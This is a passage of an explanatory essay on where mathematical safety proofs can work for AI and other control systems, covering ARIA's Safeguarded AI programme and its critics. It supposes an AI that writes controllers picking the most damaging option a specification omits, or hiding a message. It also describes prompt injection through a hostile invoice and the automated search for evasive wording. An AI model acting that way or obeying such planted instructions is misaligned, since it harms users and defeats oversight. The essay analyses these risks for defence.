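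A good record also applies only to conditions like those the cars have driven in. Quartz (2026) reports that Waymo's cars drive only on city roads that the company has mapped in advance, so their record is weak evidence of how safely they would drive on icy country roads. A major software update could also raise or lower the crash rate. Few people in that traffic were trying to make the cars crash, so the record may not hold under deliberate attack. KataGo also had an excellent record before it lost to an opponent trained to beat it.

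The RSS formula can't show how often real traffic breaks its limits. A regulator who wants to know whether robotaxis are safer than human drivers needs the crash statistics. The formula is more useful for deciding which actions an unverified driving program may take.

### Network defence

An attacker on a computer network can use moves that the defender's model doesn't contain. In January 2018, researchers disclosed Spectre, an attack that exploits the way processors guess which instructions will come next and run them early. This affects the timing of later memory accesses, which an attacker can use to work out secret data. The attack could have worked even if an engineer had correctly proved that one program never reads another's memory, because the usual models of a processor left out timing.

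An attacker needs only one undefended route. The list of attacks keeps growing as people find new software flaws, and attackers can also steal a password or bribe an employee. *Position: Certified Robustness Does Not (Yet) Imply Model Security* (2025) describes a similar pattern in attacks on machine-learning systems, in which researchers devised a defence against one attack, others found a way around it, and the cycle began again.

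A filter's rule is much easier to verify than the security of the whole network. Suppose a waterworks puts a filter in front of its pump controller, with three rules that apply in order:

1. Allow messages from the engineer's computer to the pump controller.
2. Block all other messages to the pump controller.
3. Allow everything else.

A message header with two 32-bit addresses, two 16-bit port numbers and an 8-bit protocol code has 2^104 (about 2 × 10^31) possible values, but the proof needs only two cases. Rule 1 allows messages to the pump controller from the engineer's address, and rule 2 blocks those from any other address. If someone swapped rules 2 and 3, a verifier would immediately find a message that gets through when it should not.

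This proof holds for every attacker who has to send messages through the filter, including one who knows the rules. It does not cover an attacker who takes over the engineer's computer, forges its address or plugs a cable in behind the filter. Designers can turn each of these attacks into a separate bounded problem, for example by requiring a cryptographic signature on every message, but nobody can show that the list of attacks is complete.

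### Financial trading

A trading program faces a different difficulty, because its own trades can change how the market behaves. Suppose a fund finds that a company's shares have usually recovered after falling 5 percent, and writes a program that buys 100,000 shares whenever they fall that much. Other traders may notice the pattern, buy just before the fund does and sell to it at a higher price. Price data from before the fund started using its rule would not reveal this problem, however much the fund collected, because other traders did not yet have the fund's purchases to exploit.

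The environment is therefore not stationary, and nobody knows a useful limit on how fast it changes. Prices also react to outside news, and the program can't observe most of the relevant state, such as what other traders own and plan to do. A proof that the program will make money would need limits on all of this.

A proof that the program never holds more than 1,000 shares needs none of it. A checker adds the shares the program owns to those in its outstanding buy orders, and rejects any new order that would take the total above 1,000. If the program owns 700 shares and has orders for 200 more, the checker rejects an order for another 150. When a buy order goes through, its shares move from the outstanding orders to the shares owned, so the total stays the same. Sales and confirmed cancellations reduce it. The limit therefore holds whatever the market or other traders do.

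The position limit caps the loss on any one holding, because a share price can't fall below zero. At €50 a share, 1,000 shares can lose at most €50,000. But the limit does not cap losses over time. A faulty program could buy 1,000 shares at €50.10 and sell them at €50.00, losing €100 each time. A thousand repetitions would lose €100,000 without breaking the limit.

A second rule can deal with this. If the program must stop trading once it has lost €10,000, and never buys shares that would bring its holding above €50,000, it can't lose much more than €60,000 in total. That argument doesn't work for short selling, in which a trader sells borrowed shares and has to buy them back later, because the price can rise without limit.

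Such simple checks can matter a lot. In August 2012, faulty software at the US broker Knight Capital sent millions of unintended orders, and the firm lost more than $440 million in about 45 minutes. US regulators later found that the account receiving the unwanted shares had a $2 million limit, but no automatic control enforced it.

### Open conversation

Nobody can write down which messages are acceptable in a conversation, so a faster computer would not make conversation verifiable. The possible messages are, in one sense, as easy to list as the moves in Go. With a vocabulary of 10,000 words, there are 10^200 messages of 50 words.

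A chatbot can be required never to give harmful advice, but whether advice is harmful depends largely on the reader. "The house is empty until Sunday" is useful to a neighbour who feeds the cat and also to a burglar. The harm may come long after the conversation ends, when someone combines the answer with others or passes it on. A model of the consequences would have to include everyone the message might reach. Unlike Go, conversation therefore has neither a specification nor a world model.

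Rules about the form of a message are easy to verify but do little to restrict its meaning. For example, a filter meant to stop an assistant from revealing credit card details can provably block every reply that contains a 16-digit number, but the assistant could still spell out the digits in words or split them between two replies.

Proofs become more useful when the AI system can act as well as talk. Suppose an assistant reads its user's email and can make payments. An attacker sends an invoice with hidden instructions to pay a different account, which is known as prompt injection. A program could scan for malicious text, but the attacker can keep rewording the message until it gets through.

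*AutoDojo* (2026) automates this kind of attack by searching for wording that gets past whatever defence is in place. If the defender trains a detector on the successful attacks, the search starts again, much as new adversaries beat each retrained version of KataGo. The defences that held up best restricted where the information in each of the assistant's actions could come from, rather than trying to recognise malicious text.

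A permission check for payments could accept only account numbers from a list that the user has approved and the assistant can't change. An account number that appeared only in an email would then never reach the payment system, whatever the email said and however the language model interpreted it. The proof concerns only a short program that compares two numbers, so it doesn't need a definition of malicious text.

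The attacker could still change the amount on an invoice from an approved supplier, so the check also needs a spending limit. A limit of €500 a day would cap wrong payments at that amount, all to accounts the user had approved. The assistant could also falsely tell the user that a supplier had changed banks and that the list needed updating, and the permission check would not stop the user from believing it.

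## How funders and critics draw the line

Supporters and critics of mathematical guarantees for AI agree that nobody can prove an open-ended conversation safe, and that engineers can verify some software. They disagree about many of the cases between these, including power grids, supply chains and machines that make DNA. Their judgements are weaker evidence than a theorem or a test, because they are informed expectations and both funders and critics have a stake in the answer. But the judgements also cover problems where nobody has yet tried verification.

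### ARIA's criteria in 2024

In August 2024 ARIA invited teams to find practical uses for its £59 million Safeguarded AI programme. The call for proposals gave seven criteria for a suitable problem. Three concerned the project's value and setting: a solution had to be worth billions of pounds, unreliability had to be holding back the use of AI, and teams needed a way to deal with any bias in the data. The other four were closer to the conditions needed for a proof.

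| ARIA's criterion | What it requires | Related condition for a proof |
|---|---|---|
| Known in principle | No major unsolved science, and nothing essential that is too hard to measure | Known dynamics, adequate observation |
| Predictable in principle | Small errors in the starting data don't swamp the prediction | Bounded uncertainty |
| Scalability | Test problems that range from simple to complex | None (larger problems usually have more state variables) |
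| Existing baseline | A current method to compare with | None |

ARIA wanted problems whose main difficulty is that "there's just a lot of moving parts", although verification theory treats a large number of state variables as one of the main obstacles. ARIA's preference makes sense for a research funder, because better tools can make large systems easier to handle but can't replace missing scientific knowledge. The ten connected tanks have many moving parts, for example, but a contract between neighbours makes the proof short. Still, the number of parts is a poor guide to difficulty, since tools have analysed sparse linear systems with a billion variables and failed on some nonlinear systems with ten or fewer.

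Scalable test problems help researchers find out where a method stops working. A team studying dispatch, for example, could start with three buses and work up to hundreds. Comparing a verified controller with an existing baseline shows whether it is better than what operators already use, though neither test problems nor baselines make a proof easier to find.

The predictability criterion excludes problems in which small errors grow quickly. If a forecast error doubles every hour, an error of 1 mm becomes about a metre in 10 hours, and measuring a thousand times more precisely extends the forecast by only another 10 hours.

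A controller can sometimes work without a long forecast because it can correct errors as they arise. In a simplified model of a balanced broom, the tilt doubles at every step, a draught changes it by up to 0.1 degrees, and the sensor is off by at most 0.1 degrees. If the controller subtracts twice the measured tilt at each step, the sensor error leaves a tilt of at most 0.2 degrees and the draught adds at most 0.1. The broom therefore stays within 0.3 degrees of upright indefinitely, even though nobody could predict which way it would fall if left alone.

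ARIA didn't mention a stationary environment or an adversary in its criteria. Its list of possible applications was also broader than the criteria suggest, and included weather prediction, a standard example of sensitivity to starting conditions, as well as personalised teaching and robots that work among people. ARIA described these as areas it was exploring, so they may not have met the criteria.

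### Crowds and individuals

Ammann, who now directs the programme, draws a similar boundary in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*. She considers the approach a good fit where the science is solid and chaos does not dominate, as in managing electricity grids and supply chains, and a poorer fit where the outcome depends on what individual people do, unless their actions average out reliably. She also rules out chatbots, because language is too open-ended for anyone to define safety formally.

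Averaging can make a group much easier to predict than any one of its members. Suppose each of 10,000 homes has a 2-kilowatt heater that is on 10 percent of the time. Nobody can say whether a particular heater will be on at noon, but if the homes behave independently, total demand will be between 1,700 and 2,300 kilowatts with more than 99.9999 percent probability.

This calculation fails in a cold spell, because people turn on their heaters at the same time and demand could reach 20,000 kilowatts. A controller can also cause many devices to draw power at once. The University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025) describes SAGEflex, an ARIA pilot that aims to coordinate millions of electric vehicles, heat pumps and batteries. If 10,000 car chargers of 7 kilowatts each respond to the same low price, they can add 70 megawatts of demand at once.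 A proof for such a system would have to cover how the devices influence one another.

Averages also don't help when the specification protects each person. If one pedestrian in 10,000 steps into the road without looking, a city can use that figure to plan its ambulance service, but a car can't rely on it when approaching a particular pedestrian.

However, individual behaviour does not prevent a control problem from being verified in advance if that behaviour has a useful limit. The formula for a safe distance between two cars allows the front driver to brake at any moment and limits only how hard that car can brake. It is therefore better to test whether such a limit exists than whether individuals matter.

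### Proofs about models

The critic Andrew Dickson argues that any proof will be about a simplified model, not the world itself. One of his examples is the Perseverance rover's landing on Mars. Engineers had a guarantee that the onboard software would run as designed, but not that the landing would succeed.

Ammann agrees that no model is perfect, but replies that a sound overapproximation is enough. She also relies on run-time monitoring, with a backup controller for when the data don't match the model.

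A sound overapproximation is easiest to trust when a physical constraint enforces its limits. If the tank's inlet pipe can't carry more than 4 cm of water per step, even a record storm won't exceed that. If the 4 cm comes only from past measurements, it is a forecast, and Dickson's objection still applies. Monitoring helps if the disagreement appears early enough for the backup to act, as it would with a slowly rising water level. When a front car hits a wall, there is almost no warning.

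Dickson also objects that a proof would need detailed data on the starting state of everything relevant. Ammann replies that a range of starting values is often enough. It is enough for the tank, where one proof covers every starting level from 10 to 100 cm. In surgery the range can be too wide to be useful, for example when the depth of an artery is unknown.

A model that an AI system learns from data can have less obvious gaps. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) warn in *Towards Safe World Models* that accurate predictions don't establish safety. A model trained to predict what matters for a task may leave out facts that matter for safety. A delivery robot's model could predict travel times well without distinguishing a child from a cardboard box, if both delay the robot equally. Planning can make such errors worse, because a program that searches for the best action tends to pick actions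 whose results the model predicts too optimistically.

### Moving the problem

Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a widely used software-testing tool, makes a related objection in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*. Researchers who prove an AI system safe in a world model still have to show that the model matches reality. He says of the original problem that "you've just moved it around a bit". He would rather researchers spent the time listing possible dangers and examining each one directly.

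Replacing one question with another is useful if the new question is easier to answer. For the tank, the original question is whether any of countless sequences of inflows could cause a flood. The proof replaces it with questions about the largest inflow and the pump's capacity, which an engineer can investigate with a flow meter. For a chatbot, the new question is how every possible reader would respond to every possible message, which is no easier to answer than the original.

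The dispute over DNA synthesis machines includes both kinds of problem. Some researchers have proposed machines that provably make only safe DNA. Dickson doubts this is achievable, and Hatfield-Dodds says it would take something like "a thousand years of progress in microbiology". Ammann suggests a narrower test, which checks whether any of a virus's proteins could help it enter human cells. She points out that this would also block some useful gene therapies. The test still requires reliable predictions of how proteins interact, and it covers only one kind of harm.

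Steve Omohundro, a co-author of the original proposal for such machines, replied that the authors had meant a simpler machine, which would make only sequences on a list approved by a biosafety board. Engineers could verify the program that compares a sequence with the list, and would then have to protect the machine against tampering. The board would have the harder task of deciding which sequences are safe, and the proof would not prevent harm if the board approved a dangerous one. But the board could examine each sequence before adding it to the list, whereas the original proposal required a general theory of harmful DNA.

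In a comment on Ammann's essay, Hatfield-Dodds calls the claim that useful conservative models are feasible "risible" and asks for a demonstration. This is too strong as a general statement, because the proofs for CERN's interlocks and the driverless metro line in Paris are useful even though they rely on assumptions about the systems' surroundings. But these are closed systems, and Hatfield-Dodds's more specific complaint is that supporters use such systems to show that proofs are feasible, then point to advanced AI in general to show that proofs are important.

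Ammann answers part of this complaint. She doesn't claim to solve every AI risk, and argues that many narrow applications could together protect power, water and other essential services. She says more domains are suitable than people might think, but gives no estimate of how much of the economy they cover.

Hatfield-Dodds also says that a real guarantee would make monitoring pointless. But the guarantee is conditional, and the monitor checks some of its conditions. Readers can miss this because of the word "guaranteed". In the same discussion, one researcher who works on the approach called the name "guaranteed-safe AI" a misnomer.

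### Harms missing from the specification

Ammann quotes a comment by the computer scientist Thomas Dietterich that "safety in an open world cannot be proved". Dietterich argues that a proof would require a perfect measure of one's own ignorance. To prove that the chance of harm is below 1 percent, for example, researchers would have to know how likely it is that their model leaves out something important, which they can't calculate from the model itself.

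Ammann replies that a specification doesn't have to define safety in general. It can list particular states to avoid, or require only that a backup controller can still bring the system to safety. People can read and criticise a written specification, and AI tools can help them look for gaps.

These replies narrow the claim but don't refute Dietterich. The danger is that someone will mistake a proof about the tank's level for a proof that the tank, or the whole waterworks, is safe.

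Suppose the tank's steps last one minute and the inflow is a steady 3 cm per step. The verified controller turns the pump on at 50 cm, off a minute later at 47 cm, and on again at 50 cm. That makes 30 starts an hour. If the motor can withstand only 10, the controller will eventually burn it out, even though it meets its specification at every step until then.

A more conservative range of inflows would not reveal this problem. A monitor that tracked the water level would not detect a problem until the motor failed, and a backup controller built to the same specification might wear out the motor just as fast. All three safeguards can protect against motor wear only if someone has anticipated it.

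One simple repair is for the controller to turn the pump on at 80 cm and leave it running until the level falls to 30 cm. The level changes by at most 4 cm per minute, so it takes at least 13 minutes to fall and another 13 to rise again. The pump therefore starts at most three times in any hour, and the level stays between 26 and 84 cm.

Ammann's suggestion of using AI to look for gaps is the most promising reply here. A program could simulate a day of operation and show the operator that the pump had started 720 times, but the operator would still need to know that this was too many.

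A harm missing from the specification is more serious if the AI that writes the controller might be working against its users. With the original kind of rule, any whole-number switching level from 14 to 96 cm keeps the tank within its limits, so the AI can choose among 83 controllers. It could choose the one that does the most damage in a way the specification doesn't mention, or use the choice to pass on a hidden message.

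Ammann proposes requiring a proof that the solution is the only one possible. If the specification also demands the largest margin from both limits, only 55 cm qualifies, so the AI can only give that answer or decline. This doesn't prevent the harm that the specification omits, because a controller that switches at 55 cm would start the motor just as often.

### ARIA's turn to cybersecurity

In the 2024 call, ARIA deliberately left verified software aside. It considered software highly suitable because the specification already implies the world model, so nobody has to build one separately. But it wanted to change people's view of what was possible, and thought AI researchers already saw verified software as possible and valuable.

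In the autumn of 2025, ARIA cancelled a competition that had offered £18 million to a single organisation to develop specialised machine learning for the programme, with a deadline of 1 October. In November, Dalrymple, the programme's director at the time, explained why in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025). Each of the last four or five leading AI models had been more capable than he had expected, so he thought most of the abilities ARIA planned to pay for would soon arrive anyway. ARIA would instead expand the tools that such models could use to build and check proofs.

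Dalrymple wanted the first demonstration to be a verified firewall that would protect the internet connections of power grids, water systems and air traffic control. He argued that faster AI progress left less time to make a difference, and that information technology gives quicker feedback on what works.

Early in 2026, ARIA also dropped the second round of funding for physical applications. That round was meant to demonstrate a safer way to deploy powerful AI than a general chat service. ARIA said rapid progress had disproved the assumption that developers might not make high-risk models openly available. It decided to focus on cybersecurity, where it considered the need most urgent.

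In a thesis of May 2026, Ammann gives a further reason. International agreement to deploy powerful AI only through verified gatekeepers had become less likely, so the programme would try to make society more resilient. Ammann puts cybersecurity first partly because AI is getting better at attacking computers. An earlier US defence programme, HACMS, had also shown that verified software could withstand sustained attacks by testers, including on a crewed helicopter. Such proofs took a lot of work, but AI might now reduce it. Energy, transport, industrial processes and medical devices are to follow as the tools mature. Ammann leaves open whether to invite further applications in 2027.

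None of these reasons was that an attempt to control a physical system had failed. ARIA let the existing pilots finish and considered extending a few that had made "exceptional progress". But it also gave up a useful test by dropping the second round, which would have paid two to four teams to turn their ideas into products. ARIA had hoped that an operator would be using one by 2028.

The change is weak evidence that software is a quicker place to start, which fits the results for interlocks and railway signals. Starting with software does not avoid every difficulty, because attackers can act outside the model. ARIA's current cybersecurity call requires teams to state which attacks their proofs cover, and a separate team then tries to break each system. A successful attack can expose a missing assumption, but the list of assumptions may still be incomplete even if every attack fails.

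### Results from the pilots

ARIA set aside £5.4 million for about ten pilots and funded nine teams. It asked them to study what users needed, draft models and specifications by hand, assemble test problems and plan a route to deployment. It did not ask for a working verified controller, so the lack of one would not count as a failure.

The University of Oxford's April 2025 announcement describes aims rather than results. Besides SAGEflex, it covers a project on AI that manages business processes. The researchers planned to use PRISM, a tool that calculates probabilities in models of random processes. They could use it, for example, to work out how often an automated system would miss a deadline for handling insurance claims. The answer would depend on assumptions about how quickly staff and customers respond, so the project has to deal with the human behaviour that Ammann warns about in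 drawing the boundary.

ARIA has reported more about SAILS, a pilot on pharmaceutical supply chains led by the start-up HASH. The team interviewed more than 80 people in the industry, built mathematical models of its processes and identified promising uses. It is now working with industrial partners to build and test products. The work so far shows that a team can build explicit models of part of a large industry, but it doesn't yet show that a team can prove a controller safe for a working supply chain.

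Part of such a problem is as simple as the water tank. Suppose a vaccine depot starts with 200 doses, orders a replacement for each dose as it leaves, and receives every order five days later. If hospitals never take more than 40 doses a day, at most 200 doses are on order at any time, so the depot can always meet demand, and proving this doesn't require predicting any individual patient's needs.

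Ink & Switch, a research lab, describes a harder case in which vaccine demand surges during a pandemic while a factory is short of staff and there is too little refrigerated transport. If demand at the depot rises to 100 doses a day, the stock runs out after two days. Demand from individual patients no longer averages out, because they need the vaccine at the same time, and the pandemic may also be causing the shortages that delay deliveries.

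A larger stock would protect against a larger surge, but someone has to decide how large a surge to plan for. HASH created synthetic supply-chain data for its models and experiments. A team can use such data to build and test its tools, but it needs evidence from real supply chains to learn how far demand might rise or how late deliveries might be.
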